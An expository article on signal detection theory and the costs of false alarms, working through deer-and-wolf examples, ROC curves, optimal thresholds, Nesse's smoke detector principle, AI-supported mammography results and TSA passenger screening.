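# Signal detection and the cost of false alarms when threats are uncertain

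## The two kinds of error, and the difference between seeing well and responding readily

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides, on unclear evidence, whether something is there. It grew out of statistics and radar engineering in the first half of the twentieth century. Psychologists then used it to study hearing, sight and memory, and medical researchers now use it to judge diagnostic tests. The theory gives separate measures of how well an observer can tell danger from safety and how much evidence the observer wants before acting, whereas a simple count of errors mixes the two.

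Suppose a deer hears a rustle that either a wolf or the wind could have made. The deer can run or keep grazing, so there are four possible outcomes. Running from a wolf is a hit, and ignoring a wolf is a miss. Running from the wind is a false alarm, and ignoring the wind is a correct rejection. After a false alarm, the deer has lost some energy and a few minutes of feeding, while a miss can get it killed. The base rate is the probability that a threat is present before the deer has any evidence about this particular rustle. If wolves cause one rustle in fifty, the base rate is 2%.

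The deer can't directly perceive what made the noise. It has only clues such as loudness, rhythm and perhaps a trace of scent. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy similarly describes a person who half hears footsteps on a foggy street. Landy supposes that the brain combines the clues into a single number for the strength of the evidence, which tends to be higher when someone is there than when no one is. The number also varies from one occasion to the next when the cause stays the same, partly because wind, distance and the heaviness of the wolf's tread vary, and partly because nerve cells respond a little differently to identical sounds.

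A plot of how often each value of the evidence occurs shows a bell-shaped curve for harmless rustles and another, further to the right, for wolves. The standard version of the theory assumes that both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. About 68% of the values in a normal distribution fall within one standard deviation of the average. The curves overlap, so a deer that hears a rustle in the overlapping range will sometimes be wrong whatever it does.

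Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. The criterion is the level of evidence at which the deer starts to run. Keener hearing gives a deer a larger d′. Becoming jumpier lowers its criterion but leaves d′ unchanged, so the deer escapes more wolves but also runs from more gusts of wind.

### Computing sensitivity and criterion

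Nobody can see the two curves inside an observer's head, but two observable proportions are enough to recover their separation and the place of the criterion. The hit rate H is the share of threats to which the observer responds. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless occasions on which the observer responds. Landy works through an example with 60 occasions of each kind, which fits the deer as well as any laboratory subject:

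| | Runs | Grazes on |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf (60 rustles) | 47 hits | 13 misses |
| No wolf (60 rustles) | 21 false alarms | 39 correct rejections |

Here H is 47/60, or 0.783, and FA is 21/60, or 0.35. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on the base rate.

The next step turns proportions into distances. On a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the average of the harmless curve at 0, and let k be the position of the criterion. The false-alarm rate is the area of the harmless curve to the right of k, which means that k lies at −z(FA). The hit rate is the area of the wolf curve to the right of k, which means that the average of the wolf curve lies a further z(H) above k. Adding the two distances gives the separation:

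d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

By convention the criterion, written c, counts from the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is at d′/2, and subtracting it from k gives:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

For the deer, z(0.783) is 0.784 and z(0.35) is −0.385. Sensitivity is therefore 0.784 + 0.385, or 1.17, and the criterion is −½(0.784 − 0.385), or −0.20. The negative criterion means that the deer responds readily, since its threshold for running is a fifth of a standard deviation below the midpoint. A positive criterion would mean that it was reluctant to respond. Landy gives the criterion as 0.385 because he measures the same point from the average of the harmless curve. Textbooks call the reluctant observer "conservative" and the ready one "liberal", which is confusing when the subject is danger, because most people would call the deer that bolts at every sound the cautious one.

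The formulas can't be used if the deer escapes all 60 wolves, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts before calculating the rates. With the counts in this example, the correction only lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15.

Wixted's encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) illustrates why the ability to tell old from new should be measured separately from the readiness to say "old". Two imaginary people study some faces, then say of each face in a longer series whether they have seen it before. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. They distinguish old faces from new equally well, with a d′ of 2.0 for both, but the second has a criterion of about −1 and says "old" on much weaker evidence. A researcher who looked only at accuracy averaged over old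 and new faces, which is 84% for the first and 74% for the second, would wrongly conclude that the second has the worse memory.

*Statistical Decision Theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) reports that, across thousands of applications, the two quantities are largely separate in real observers. A louder or brighter signal mostly changes d′, and a change in the consequences of errors mostly changes the criterion.

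### The ROC curve

Wixted's two people could be one person on two different days. If someone with a d′ of 2 changes only the criterion, the hit rate and false-alarm rate rise and fall together. A reluctant observer, with c at +1, has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. At the midpoint, where c is 0, the rates are 84% and 16%, and at −1 they are 98% and 50%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible criterion at a given sensitivity. Changing the criterion moves the observer along the curve, and only a change in sensitivity can move the observer off it.

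The curve is steep at the left and flat at the right. Ashby and Wenger prove that its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that criterion, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is present than if it is absent. In the equal-spread model, the logarithm of this ratio is d′ times c. With a d′ of 2 and a criterion of +1, the ratio is about 7.4, so if the observer responds slightly more readily, hits rise about seven times as fast as false alarms. At a criterion of −1, the ratio is 0.14, and hits rise only about a seventh as fast as false alarms. Whether responding more readily is worthwhile depends on the base rate and on the harm each error does.

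The area under the curve measures sensitivity without depending on any one criterion. Landy shows that it equals the share of correct answers when an observer gets one signal and one example of noise and has to pick out the signal. A detector that does no better than chance scores 0.5. The deer with a d′ of 1.17 would score about 0.80, and a d′ of 2 gives about 0.92.

Many measured curves are lopsided, which suggests that the two bell curves have different spreads. In that case, a single pair of rates no longer fixes the sensitivity, because the d′ calculated from them depends on where the criterion was. Researchers therefore collect several points on the curve, often by asking for confidence on a five-point scale, which yields four criteria at once. If evidence from threats varies much more than evidence from harmless causes, very low readings point to a threat as well as very high ones.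 A deer in that position should run from both a loud rustle and an unusual hush, which requires two criteria.

### From radar to the senses

Parts of signal detection theory are older than the theory itself. In the 1930s the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson distinguished two ways a statistical test can fail, which correspond to the false alarm and the miss. Ashby and Wenger trace the words "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" to the Second World War, when crews had to decide from uncertain readings whether to drop a depth charge on what might be a submarine.

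Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, gave the engineering problem its general form. An observer receives a fluctuating voltage and must say whether it contains a signal or only noise. They showed that a receiver that computes the likelihood ratio of the voltage is optimal under each definition of "best" then in use. The observer answers yes whenever the ratio exceeds a set operating level. The paper left the choice of level to the observer and used ROC curves to show the consequences.

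In the same year, Tanner and Swets's *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954) applied this to people looking for faint flashes on an evenly lit background. Their companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954), reported two experiments in which observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain. David Green and John Swets collected the first decade's work in their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which is still the classic reference.

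Signal detection theory replaced the idea of a fixed sensory threshold. In the simplest threshold model, a flash either crosses the threshold and the person sees it, or falls short and leaves no trace, so false alarms are just guesses. Suppose the person truly sees a proportion p of the flashes and says yes to a share g of everything else. The false-alarm rate is g and the hit rate is p + (1 − p)g, so the ROC is a straight line, whereas the bell-curve model predicts a curve. If an observer with 50% hits and 2% false alarms becomes readier to say yes and false alarms rise to 16%, the threshold model predicts about 57% hits, because the extra hits are only lucky guesses. The bell-curve model predicts 84%, because the extra yeses draw on weak but real evidence. Experiments on the senses produced curved ROCs, which ruled out the simple threshold model. More elaborate threshold models predict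 a line with one bend, and memory researchers have disputed for much longer whether the underlying signal is continuous.

Sensitivity depends on more than the sense organ. In *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, Tanner (1961) reports that as tones grew fainter, listeners' ability to detect them fell faster than noise alone could explain. He suspected that listeners were forgetting what to listen for, since weak tones do little to refresh the memory. The excess loss disappeared when the experimenters played a louder pulse with the same pitch and timing in every interval and asked only whether the faint tone had been added to it. Tanner also counted a wavering criterion as a source of noise. An observer whose standard shifts from trial to trial will appear less sensitive than the evidence would allow.

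### More hits without more false alarms

Breast screening gives a recent case in which sensitivity improved and the criterion did not have to move. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial in *The Lancet* that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In the control group two radiologists read each examination, which is standard practice. In the other group an AI system decided which examinations needed one reader and which needed two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. With AI support the readers found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. (Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", which is a different quantity from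 d′.)

The radiologists in the control group could have reached a hit rate of 80.5% without AI by calling women back on weaker signs. The equal-spread model puts their d′ at 2.81, which at that hit rate implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%. They would have called back about 26 of every thousand healthy women instead of 15. With AI support, d′ was about 3.03. These figures are rough because they depend on the exact shape of the curves far out in the tail. The finding that radiologists discriminated better with AI support doesn't depend on that shape, because a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm rate cannot lie on the old ROC curve. The difference in hit rates was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.031).

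The trial counted a cancer as a miss only if it came to light before the next screening round or, after a woman's last scheduled screening, within two years. Such cancers were slightly rarer with AI support (1.55 per thousand women against 1.76), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from extra cancers found at screening, some of which might otherwise have stayed hidden for years. In the control group, the trial counted an undetected cancer of that kind as a correct rejection. Both hit rates are therefore probably higher than the true share of all cancers present that were detected, and the control group's is probably further off.

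### Learning from consequences

We can work out an observer's criterion from its hit rate and false-alarm rate, but not how the observer arrived at it. Ashby and Wenger point out that an observer has to learn the best value and will use worse ones on the way. Reinforcement learning is a mathematical description of this kind of learning in animals, people and computer programs. The learner improves its policy by trial and error, using the rewards and penalties that follow its actions. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "run from any rustle louder than this". A reward is a number that scores what follows an action, and a penalty is a negative reward. In one simple form, the deer keeps two estimates for each level of evidence, the average reward for running and the average reward for continuing to graze. After each action, it moves the matching estimate a fraction of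 the way towards the reward it received. If running always loses the deer one unit of food and the fraction is a tenth, an estimate that starts at 0 moves to −0.1, then to −0.19, and gradually approaches −1. The deer usually takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. If all goes well, a criterion forms at the level of evidence where the estimate for running overtakes the estimate for grazing, without the deer ever calculating a base rate or knowing the shape of either curve.

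## How the costs of errors set the best threshold

An observer who knows the base rate, the payoffs and the shape of the two bell curves can use simple algebra to find the level of evidence above which running has a higher expected payoff than grazing. This level is the optimal threshold, and it can be far from the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes.

### From payoffs to a threshold

Suppose that a deer has heard a rustle and that, given everything it heard, the probability of a wolf is q. This is the posterior probability, the probability of the threat once the observer has taken the evidence into account. The expected payoff of an action is its average result over many occasions like this one:

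running: q × (value of a hit) + (1 − q) × (value of a false alarm)

grazing: q × (value of a miss) + (1 − q) × (value of a correct rejection)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that running is better when

q × (hit − miss) > (1 − q) × (correct rejection − false alarm)

where each name stands for the value of that outcome. The bracket on the left is what the deer gains by running if there is a wolf. Call it G. The bracket on the right is what it loses by running if there is none. Call it L. Nothing else about the payoffs matters. If meeting a wolf exhausts the deer whether or not it runs, hits and misses become worse by the same amount, and G stays as it was.

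Rearranged, the rule is to run when the posterior probability q exceeds L/(L + G). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the rule for any number of categories, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost given the probability of each category.

To turn this into a rule about the evidence itself, Landy uses Bayes' rule, by which the odds of a threat after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a base rate of p, the odds before the evidence are p/(1 − p). The deer should therefore run when

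likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [(correct rejection − false alarm)/(hit − miss)]

The usual symbol for the right-hand side is β. If threats are as common as harmless occasions and the two errors do equal harm, β is 1, and the observer should pick whichever state of the world makes the evidence more probable. The value of β rises as threats become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful.

For two bell curves of equal spread, where the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times c, the optimal threshold lies this far from the midpoint:

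c = ln β/d′

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, apply the formula to an experiment in which people had to tell a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for recognising the high one. The tones were equally common, so β for answering "high" was 1/4. The best criterion is 0.4 standard deviations below the midpoint at a d′ of 3.5, but would be 1.4 below at a d′ of 1.

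Because the formula contains a logarithm, the base rate and the payoffs contribute separate terms that are added together. In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, these terms have opposite signs. A bomb on a plane is disastrous, which lowers the best criterion, but hardly any bags contain one, which raises it. A screener who considers only one of these facts will set the criterion badly, and the size of the error depends on the term left out.

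### A hundred calories against ten thousand

In *The smoke detector principle*, the evolutionary psychiatrist Nesse (2018) illustrates the rule with an animal that hears a noise that could be a lion. Fleeing costs 100 calories, and failing to flee from a real attack costs 10,000. Fleeing gives complete protection, so a hit costs the same 100 calories as a false alarm. A correct rejection costs nothing.

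For a deer in this situation, L is 100 and G is 9,900, because running from a real wolf saves 10,000 calories and uses 100. The deer should run whenever the posterior probability of a wolf exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%.

With a posterior threshold of 1%, how readily the deer should run depends on the base rate. If wolves cause 1% of rustles, the odds against a wolf are 99 to 1, which exactly cancels the cost ratio of 1 to 99. β is then 1, and the optimal threshold is the midpoint. With a d′ of 2, the deer escapes 84% of wolves and runs from 16% of harmless rustles. About 95% of its runs are still false alarms, because harmless rustles are so common.

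Wolves contribute 0.01 × (0.84 × 100 + 0.16 × 10,000), or about 17 calories, to the expected loss per rustle. Harmless rustles contribute 0.99 × 0.16 × 100, or about 16. The total, calculated before rounding, is about 32 calories. A deer that always ran would use 100 calories per rustle, and one that never ran would lose the same amount on average, 1% of 10,000. Listening therefore reduces the expected loss by about two thirds. With perfect hearing, the deer would run only from wolves and use an average of 1 calorie per rustle.

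The table changes one quantity at a time, starting from this case. Its last column gives the cost of ignoring the evidence and either always running or never running, whichever costs less.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss | d′ | Optimal c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost | Ignoring the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 32 | 100 (either) |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2 | −1.20 | 99% | 58% | 76 | 100 (always run) |
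| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2 | 1.16 | 44% | 1.6% | 7.2 | 10 (never run) |
| 1% | 100,000 | 2 | −1.16 | 98% | 56% | 72 | 100 (always run) |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2 | 1.20 | 42% | 1.4% | 7.6 | 10 (never run) |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 62 | 100 (either) |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% | 14 | 100 (either) |

Making wolves ten times as common has almost the same effect on the threshold as making a miss ten times as costly, because both divide β by about ten. When wolves are very rare, a deer using the best threshold ignores more than half of them, even though a miss is a hundred times as costly as a run. To detect the rest, it would have to run from the wind too often.

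The rule also depends on how well the response works. In an earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse notes that most defences only reduce the harm, and that the cost of responding should be compared with the size of that reduction. If running saves the deer from only half of the expected damage, the posterior threshold doubles to 2%. If running prevents only 1% of the damage, the deer uses 100 calories to save 100, so it gains nothing by running even when it can see the wolf.

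### The most accurate observer is not the best one

A deer that wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would count misses and false alarms equally. At a base rate of 1%, its β would be 99, which puts its criterion 2.3 standard deviations above the midpoint. It would judge about 99% of rustles correctly, compared with 84% for the deer that responds at the midpoint. But it would miss nine in ten wolves and lose about 90 calories per rustle, nearly three times as much as the deer at the midpoint.

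Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, find the same conflict in a milder case where false alarms do more harm than misses. Their simulated observer judges whether faces are angry. It earns 10 points for each correct judgement and loses 15 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss. Angry and calm faces are equally common, and d′ is 2. With the criterion at the midpoint, the observer is right 84% of the time and earns an average of 7.1 points per face. With a stricter criterion of 0.4, it is right 82% of the time but earns 7.5. The conflict disappears when the payoffs are even and only the base rates are unequal, because the criterion that gives the fewest errors then also earns the most.

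### What better evidence changes

β doesn't depend on d′, but the criterion that corresponds to it does. In the last two rows of the table the criterion stays at the midpoint only because β happens to be 1. Otherwise, worse evidence pushes the optimal threshold further out. At a base rate of 10%, a deer whose d′ falls from 2 to 1 should go from running at 58% of harmless rustles to running at 97% of them. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same loss of hearing should make it nearly stop running, and its hit rate drops from 44% to about 4%. In both cases the poor listener does best by acting almost as it would if it had heard nothing.

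Lynn and Barrett compare this to walking through a cluttered room in the dark. People slow down because they can't tell obstacles from bare floor, even though there are no more obstacles than with the light on and stepping on them hurts no more. In research on patients, a group with poor sensitivity and an extreme criterion may look as if it has two impairments, when the extreme criterion is a sensible adjustment to the poor sensitivity. A group with poor sensitivity and an ordinary criterion may in fact have two, because it hasn't made that adjustment.

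Nesse underrates the value of better evidence in one of his examples. He supposes that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a response and that 10% of cues come from real danger. He then raises d′ from 2 to 4 and writes that this improves things "only a little" and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. But the false-alarm rate falls from 91% to about 21%, and the expected cost falls by more than half. The 21% rate also follows from his own figure for the share of alarms that are false.

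A smaller error in the same paper shows why it helps to write out all four payoffs. For a response that costs 1 and a miss that costs 10, Nesse gives the cost ratio as 1/11. But his payoff table includes the cost of the response even when it is a hit, so G is 10 − 1 = 9 and the ratio is 1/9. With equal base rates and a d′ of 2, this correction lowers the best false-alarm rate from 58% to 54%.

### When nobody can state the costs

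Many people who have to set a threshold can't say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where the harms include anxiety and pain. They can instead set the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and then find the rule that catches the most threats within that limit.

The idea comes from Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They recall Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need for a conviction. Whether convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty depends, they write, on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

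Neyman and Pearson proved that when the false-alarm rate is capped, the best rule is again to respond when the likelihood ratio exceeds some fixed value. If a rival rule has the same false-alarm rate but responds to a different set of observations, then the observations that trigger only the likelihood-ratio rule are, when there is no threat, exactly as probable in total as those that trigger only the rival. The first group all have likelihood ratios above the fixed value and the second group all have ratios below it, so the first group is more probable when there is a threat. The rival therefore catches fewer threats at the same false-alarm rate.

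A cap may look like a way to avoid putting a price on errors, but it implies one. To find the best rule, Neyman and Pearson minimise the false-alarm rate minus k times the hit rate, and choose the constant k so that the rule just meets the cap. An observer who minimises expected cost is minimising

(1 − p) × L × (false-alarm rate) − p × G × (hit rate)

apart from a constant. Dividing by (1 − p) × L gives Neyman and Pearson's expression, with k equal to 1/β. Anyone who knows the base rate and d′ can therefore work out from a cap the costs for which it would be optimal.

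With a d′ of 2, a 5% cap on false alarms sets the criterion at 0.64, which gives a hit rate of 64% and a β of 3.6. If wolves cause 1% of rustles, this criterion is best for a deer that gains 27 times as much by running from a wolf as it loses by running from the wind. If wolves cause 10% of rustles, that ratio of gain to loss is 2.5. If they cause half, it is 0.28, so the cap makes sense only for a deer that loses more by running from the wind than it gains by running from a wolf. The ratio also depends on the quality of the evidence. If d′ rises from 2 to 4 while wolves still cause 1% of rustles, keeping the 5% cap raises the ratio from 27 to about 410, even though the deer's circumstances are otherwise the same.

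This is a good reason to calculate the implied ratio before adopting a round number such as 5%, but caps are still worth keeping. An institution can announce a cap and check from its records whether it has kept to it, even if it doesn't know the base rate and its members would never agree on the value of a life. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses the link between caps and error costs to find rules that satisfy caps by solving problems with costs.

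The cap can also apply to misses. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, sets out three aims: fewest errors, lowest weighted cost and a capped error rate. It puts the cap on errors about the rarer class, which are misses when the threat is rare. Missing no more than 1% of wolves at a d′ of 2 requires running from 63% of harmless rustles. At a base rate of 1%, this threshold is optimal only if missing a wolf is about 1,400 times as bad as running from nothing.

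Someone who sets a threshold from limited data can't be sure it will keep the false-alarm rate under a cap. Suppose an engineer records 100 harmless sounds and sets an alarm's threshold so that five of them would trigger it. The actual false-alarm rate will typically differ from 5% by a couple of percentage points, and it is about as likely to be above 5% as below. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* notes that an estimated rule that converges on the best one as data accumulate can't guarantee the cap with any finite sample. Guaranteeing it requires a margin of safety, which reduces the number of hits.

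### Worthless evidence and unlimited costs

If d′ is zero, wolves and wind sound alike. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every sound, so the deer should always run if β is below 1 and never run if β is above 1. If a run burns 100 calories and a miss loses 10,000, the deer should run from every rustle if wolves cause more than 1% of them, and otherwise never run. This matches the formula for c, which divides ln β by d′ and so moves the criterion further toward one end of the scale as d′ shrinks.

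Evidence, however good, can also lose its value when a miss is costly enough. With the base rate still at 1% and d′ at 2, the deer should run from 16% of harmless rustles if a miss costs 10,000 calories, 56% if it costs 100,000, 90% if it costs a million, and all but one or two in ten thousand if it costs a hundred million. Each tenfold increase in the cost of a miss lowers the criterion by about 1.15 standard deviations. When a miss costs a million calories, careful listening reduces the expected cost of a rustle only from 100 calories to about 95.

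If the loss from missing a wolf is finite, however large, some sounds are still faint enough for the deer to ignore, because the bell curves allow likelihood ratios arbitrarily close to zero. If the loss is infinite, any nonzero probability of a wolf makes the expected loss from staying infinite, so the deer must always run, whatever it hears.

This has the same structure as Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to cultivate belief in God however small the probability that God exists. As Bartha puts it, the infinite reward "swamps" anything that worldly pleasures could offer. Philosophers object that someone who tosses a coin and wagers only on heads has the same infinite expectation as someone who always wagers, since half of infinity is still infinity. Likewise, if the deer follows a policy that misses one wolf in a billion, its expected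 cost is infinite, the same as if it missed every wolf. The deer can avoid an infinite expected cost by running every time, but only if running is always completely safe. If running is only nearly safe, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and the theory can't rank them.

Nesse calls the readiness of bodily defences "a biological version of Pascal's Wager". The comparison is loose because the losses he considers are finite. In his example, a panicked flight uses 300 kilocalories and an attack is equivalent to losing 300,000, so an impala should ignore any noise with less than a 0.1% chance of being a predator. An animal can lose at most its remaining life and offspring, and running from everything also uses those up. People are less consistent about small, recurring losses. Nesse notes that towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a given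 hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. He suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation treats each rustle as a single decision. The deer either runs or keeps grazing and receives the payoff. It can't wait for a second sound, and running today doesn't change what it will face or know tomorrow.

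It also assumes that the deer knows the base rate, the payoffs and both bell curves. If the deer in the first row of the table believed that wolves were ten times as common as they are, or ten times as rare, it would lose about 60 calories a rustle instead of 32. A smaller error, such as setting the criterion half a standard deviation too high or too low, raises the loss only to 38. The rule about the likelihood ratio holds for curves of any shape, but the formula ln β/d′ holds only when their spreads are equal.

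The payoffs have to stay fixed and measure what the animal needs. Losing a hundred calories may matter little to a well-fed deer but kill a starving one. Nesse cites experiments in which small birds usually preferred a steady source of food but switched to a riskier one when the steady source would no longer get them through the night. Maximising their average calories would have led them to the wrong source.

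Running is all or nothing, but many defences, such as fever, coughing and anxiety, vary in strength. For these, Nesse replaces the threshold with a choice of strength. In his illustration, a defence of strength x costs 0.05x and leaves a harm of 1/(x + 0.1), so the first units of defence remove far more harm than later ones. The total cost is lowest at a strength of about 4.4, where the cost of adding slightly more defence equals the harm it prevents. Undershooting this strength by three units adds about five times as much to the total cost as overshooting it by three. If the body can't control the strength exactly, a somewhat stronger defence is therefore safer. The opposite is true when too much defence is dangerous, as when a fever is high enough to cause seizures.

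## Why a well-set alarm is usually false

Nesse uses the term "smoke detector principle" for what the rule implies when a defence does little harm and the danger it guards against is serious. A detector that goes off over burnt toast annoys its owner for a minute, but one that stays silent during a fire may leave the owner dead, so it makes sense to put up with many false alarms in return for a warning of the rare fire. Nesse argues that natural selection has set panic, pain, vomiting, cough and fever in the same way. He and the biologist George Williams first stated the principle in their 1994 book *Why We Get Sick*, and he developed it in papers published in 2001, 2005 and 2018. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his calculations, in which false alarms vastly outnumbered responses to real danger.

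The argument has four premises:

1. The response costs much less than the harm it prevents.
2. The evidence is unclear, because harmless causes can produce the same cues as the danger.
3. Harmless causes produce such cues much more often than the danger does.
4. Natural selection, or an engineer, has put the threshold close to the optimal one.

If all four hold, most responses will usually happen when there is no danger, and a false alarm is not a sign that anything is broken.

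The first premise gets most of the attention, but it can't support the conclusion without the third. If wolves caused half of all rustles, a deer that ran from every one of them would still be wrong only half the time. One of Nesse's own examples has this result. When danger and harmless causes are equally common and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a response, the best system responds to more than 99% of harmless cues, yet only 50% of its responses are false alarms. When danger causes 10% of the cues, the figure rises to 89%. The fourth premise is a working assumption that Nesse takes from behavioural ecology, where researchers often treat behaviour as if selection had shaped it directly. (Error management theory applies similar reasoning to mistakes in human judgement.)

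Nesse is mainly interested in medicine. If 95% of a patient's vomiting attacks are false alarms, a doctor who blocks one at random does no harm 19 times out of 20, and may come to think of vomiting as the disease. Nesse calls this the "clinician's illusion". Blocking a response is dangerous when the alarm is real, as when codeine suppresses a cough that was clearing the lungs and the patient gets pneumonia.

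### How many of the alarms are false

Nesse concludes from the 1% threshold in his lion example that "99% of responses will be false alarms". This is true only of responses to noises exactly at the threshold. The animal also flees from louder noises, which are more likely to come from a lion. The share of its alarms that are real is the average probability of a lion over all the noises it flees from. None of those probabilities is below 1% and most are higher, so the average is above 1% and fewer than 99% of all its responses are false alarms.

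The actual share depends on the base rate and on how good the evidence is. With a base rate p, a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate FA, it is

share of alarms that are false = (1 − p) × FA / [(1 − p) × FA + p × H]

If the deer faces the same costs and a base rate of 1%, its optimal threshold is the midpoint between the two curves. Out of 10,000 rustles, wolves cause 100 and harmless things cause 9,900. With a d′ of 2, the deer runs from 84 of the wolves and 1,571 of the harmless rustles, so about 95% of the 1,655 times it runs are false alarms.

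| d′ | Runs from wolves | Runs from harmless rustles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 3,055 | 98% |
| 2 | 84 | 1,571 | 95% |
| 3 | 93 | 661 | 88% |

When 95% of runs are false alarms, one run in 20 is from a real wolf, compared with one in 100 when 99% are false. With a d′ of 3, it is one in eight. In his 2005 paper, Nesse writes that 999 of 1,000 flights "at this response threshold" will be false alarms when an attack costs 1,000 times as much as a flight. This is correct if he means only flights from noises exactly at the threshold, but it is easy to misread as a claim about all flights. In his own worked examples, which use the same cost ratio, 50%, 89% and 65% of flights are false alarms.

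His broader conclusion still holds after the correction. The deer's d′ would have to exceed about 4.65 for most of its runs to be from real wolves. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, by Scurich, John and Burns, lists d′ values for tests in practical use, including 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Most common tests fall between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare.

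### A low false-alarm rate with almost no real alarms

The deer with a d′ of 2 runs from 16% of harmless rustles, which is its false-alarm rate, but 95% of its alarms are false. As wolves become more common, the deer's best false-alarm rate can rise while the share of its alarms that are false falls. If wolves cause 0.1% of rustles, the best rate is 1.6%, and 97% of alarms are false. If wolves cause 10%, the best rate is 58%, and 84% of alarms are false.

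Figures on fire alarms are easy to misread in the same way. According to *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems*, automatic systems produced 42.7% of Poland's false fire alarms in 2021 but only 1.3% of its real ones. An automatic alarm was therefore more likely to be false than real if Poland had more than one false alarm for every 33 real ones. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, which would require counting the times steam or dust reached a detector without setting it off.

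Airports are an extreme case because attackers are so rare. In the 2000s the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began training officers to pick out suspicious passengers by their behaviour, in a programme called SPOT. ASIS International's *Terrorists Slip Past TSA's Scientifically Untested Behavioral Threat Detection Program* (2010) reports that more than 2 billion passengers boarded planes at SPOT airports between 2004 and 2008. Officers sent 152,000 of them for extra screening, which led to 1,083 arrests. The Cato Institute notes that TSA officials found no direct link to terrorism in these cases. As far as anyone knows, every alarm about terrorism was false, even though the false-alarm rate was below one in 13,000 passengers. Officers can't have watched everyone, so the rate among the passengers they did watch was higher.

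At least 16 people later alleged to have taken part in terrorist plots passed through SPOT airports at least 23 times, and the officers stopped none of them. These misses fall short of proving that the officers couldn't recognise a terrorist. If the officers had a 10% chance of stopping such a person each time, and each passage was independent, they would still have missed all 23 about one time in eleven. With so low a false-alarm rate, a 10% hit rate would imply a d′ of about 2.5, which is good for a practical test.

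Even much better officers would have raised almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose those 23 passages were the only ones that mattered, and the officers had a d′ of 3 and the same false-alarm rate. They would have stopped about five of the 23, and 99.997% of their alarms would still have been false. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether five stops are worth questioning 152,000 innocent people and paying the officers. The TSA didn't do this calculation before it extended the programme across the country.

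Other evidence suggests that the officers' sensitivity was poor. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that people who try to detect deception from behaviour do no better than chance, or only slightly better. It also found that officers at different airports referred very different proportions of passengers, which suggests that they had no common criterion. The smoke detector principle doesn't justify these false alarms. It would if the officers' judgements carried information about who the attackers were, but if they carry none, selecting the same number of passengers at random would catch as many attackers.

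In June 2025 the US government ended Quiet Skies, another programme for watching air passengers. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* quotes the official reasons, including that the programme had been misused politically and had not stopped a single attack while costing $200 million a year. Attackers are so rare that even a good programme might go years without stopping one, so the lack of stopped attacks is weak evidence of how well officers chose whom to watch. The cost is better evidence against the programme, because the government paid it every year whether or not there was an attacker to find.

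Passengers also differ from the wolves in the deer's wood because they may study the threshold. Scurich and colleagues report that the TSA uses a risk score to choose some passengers for quicker screening but leaves the choice partly to chance, so a favourable score makes the quicker check more likely but never certain. With a fixed cut-off, a terrorist group could look for people who always qualify for it.

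### Experiments with screams and shocks

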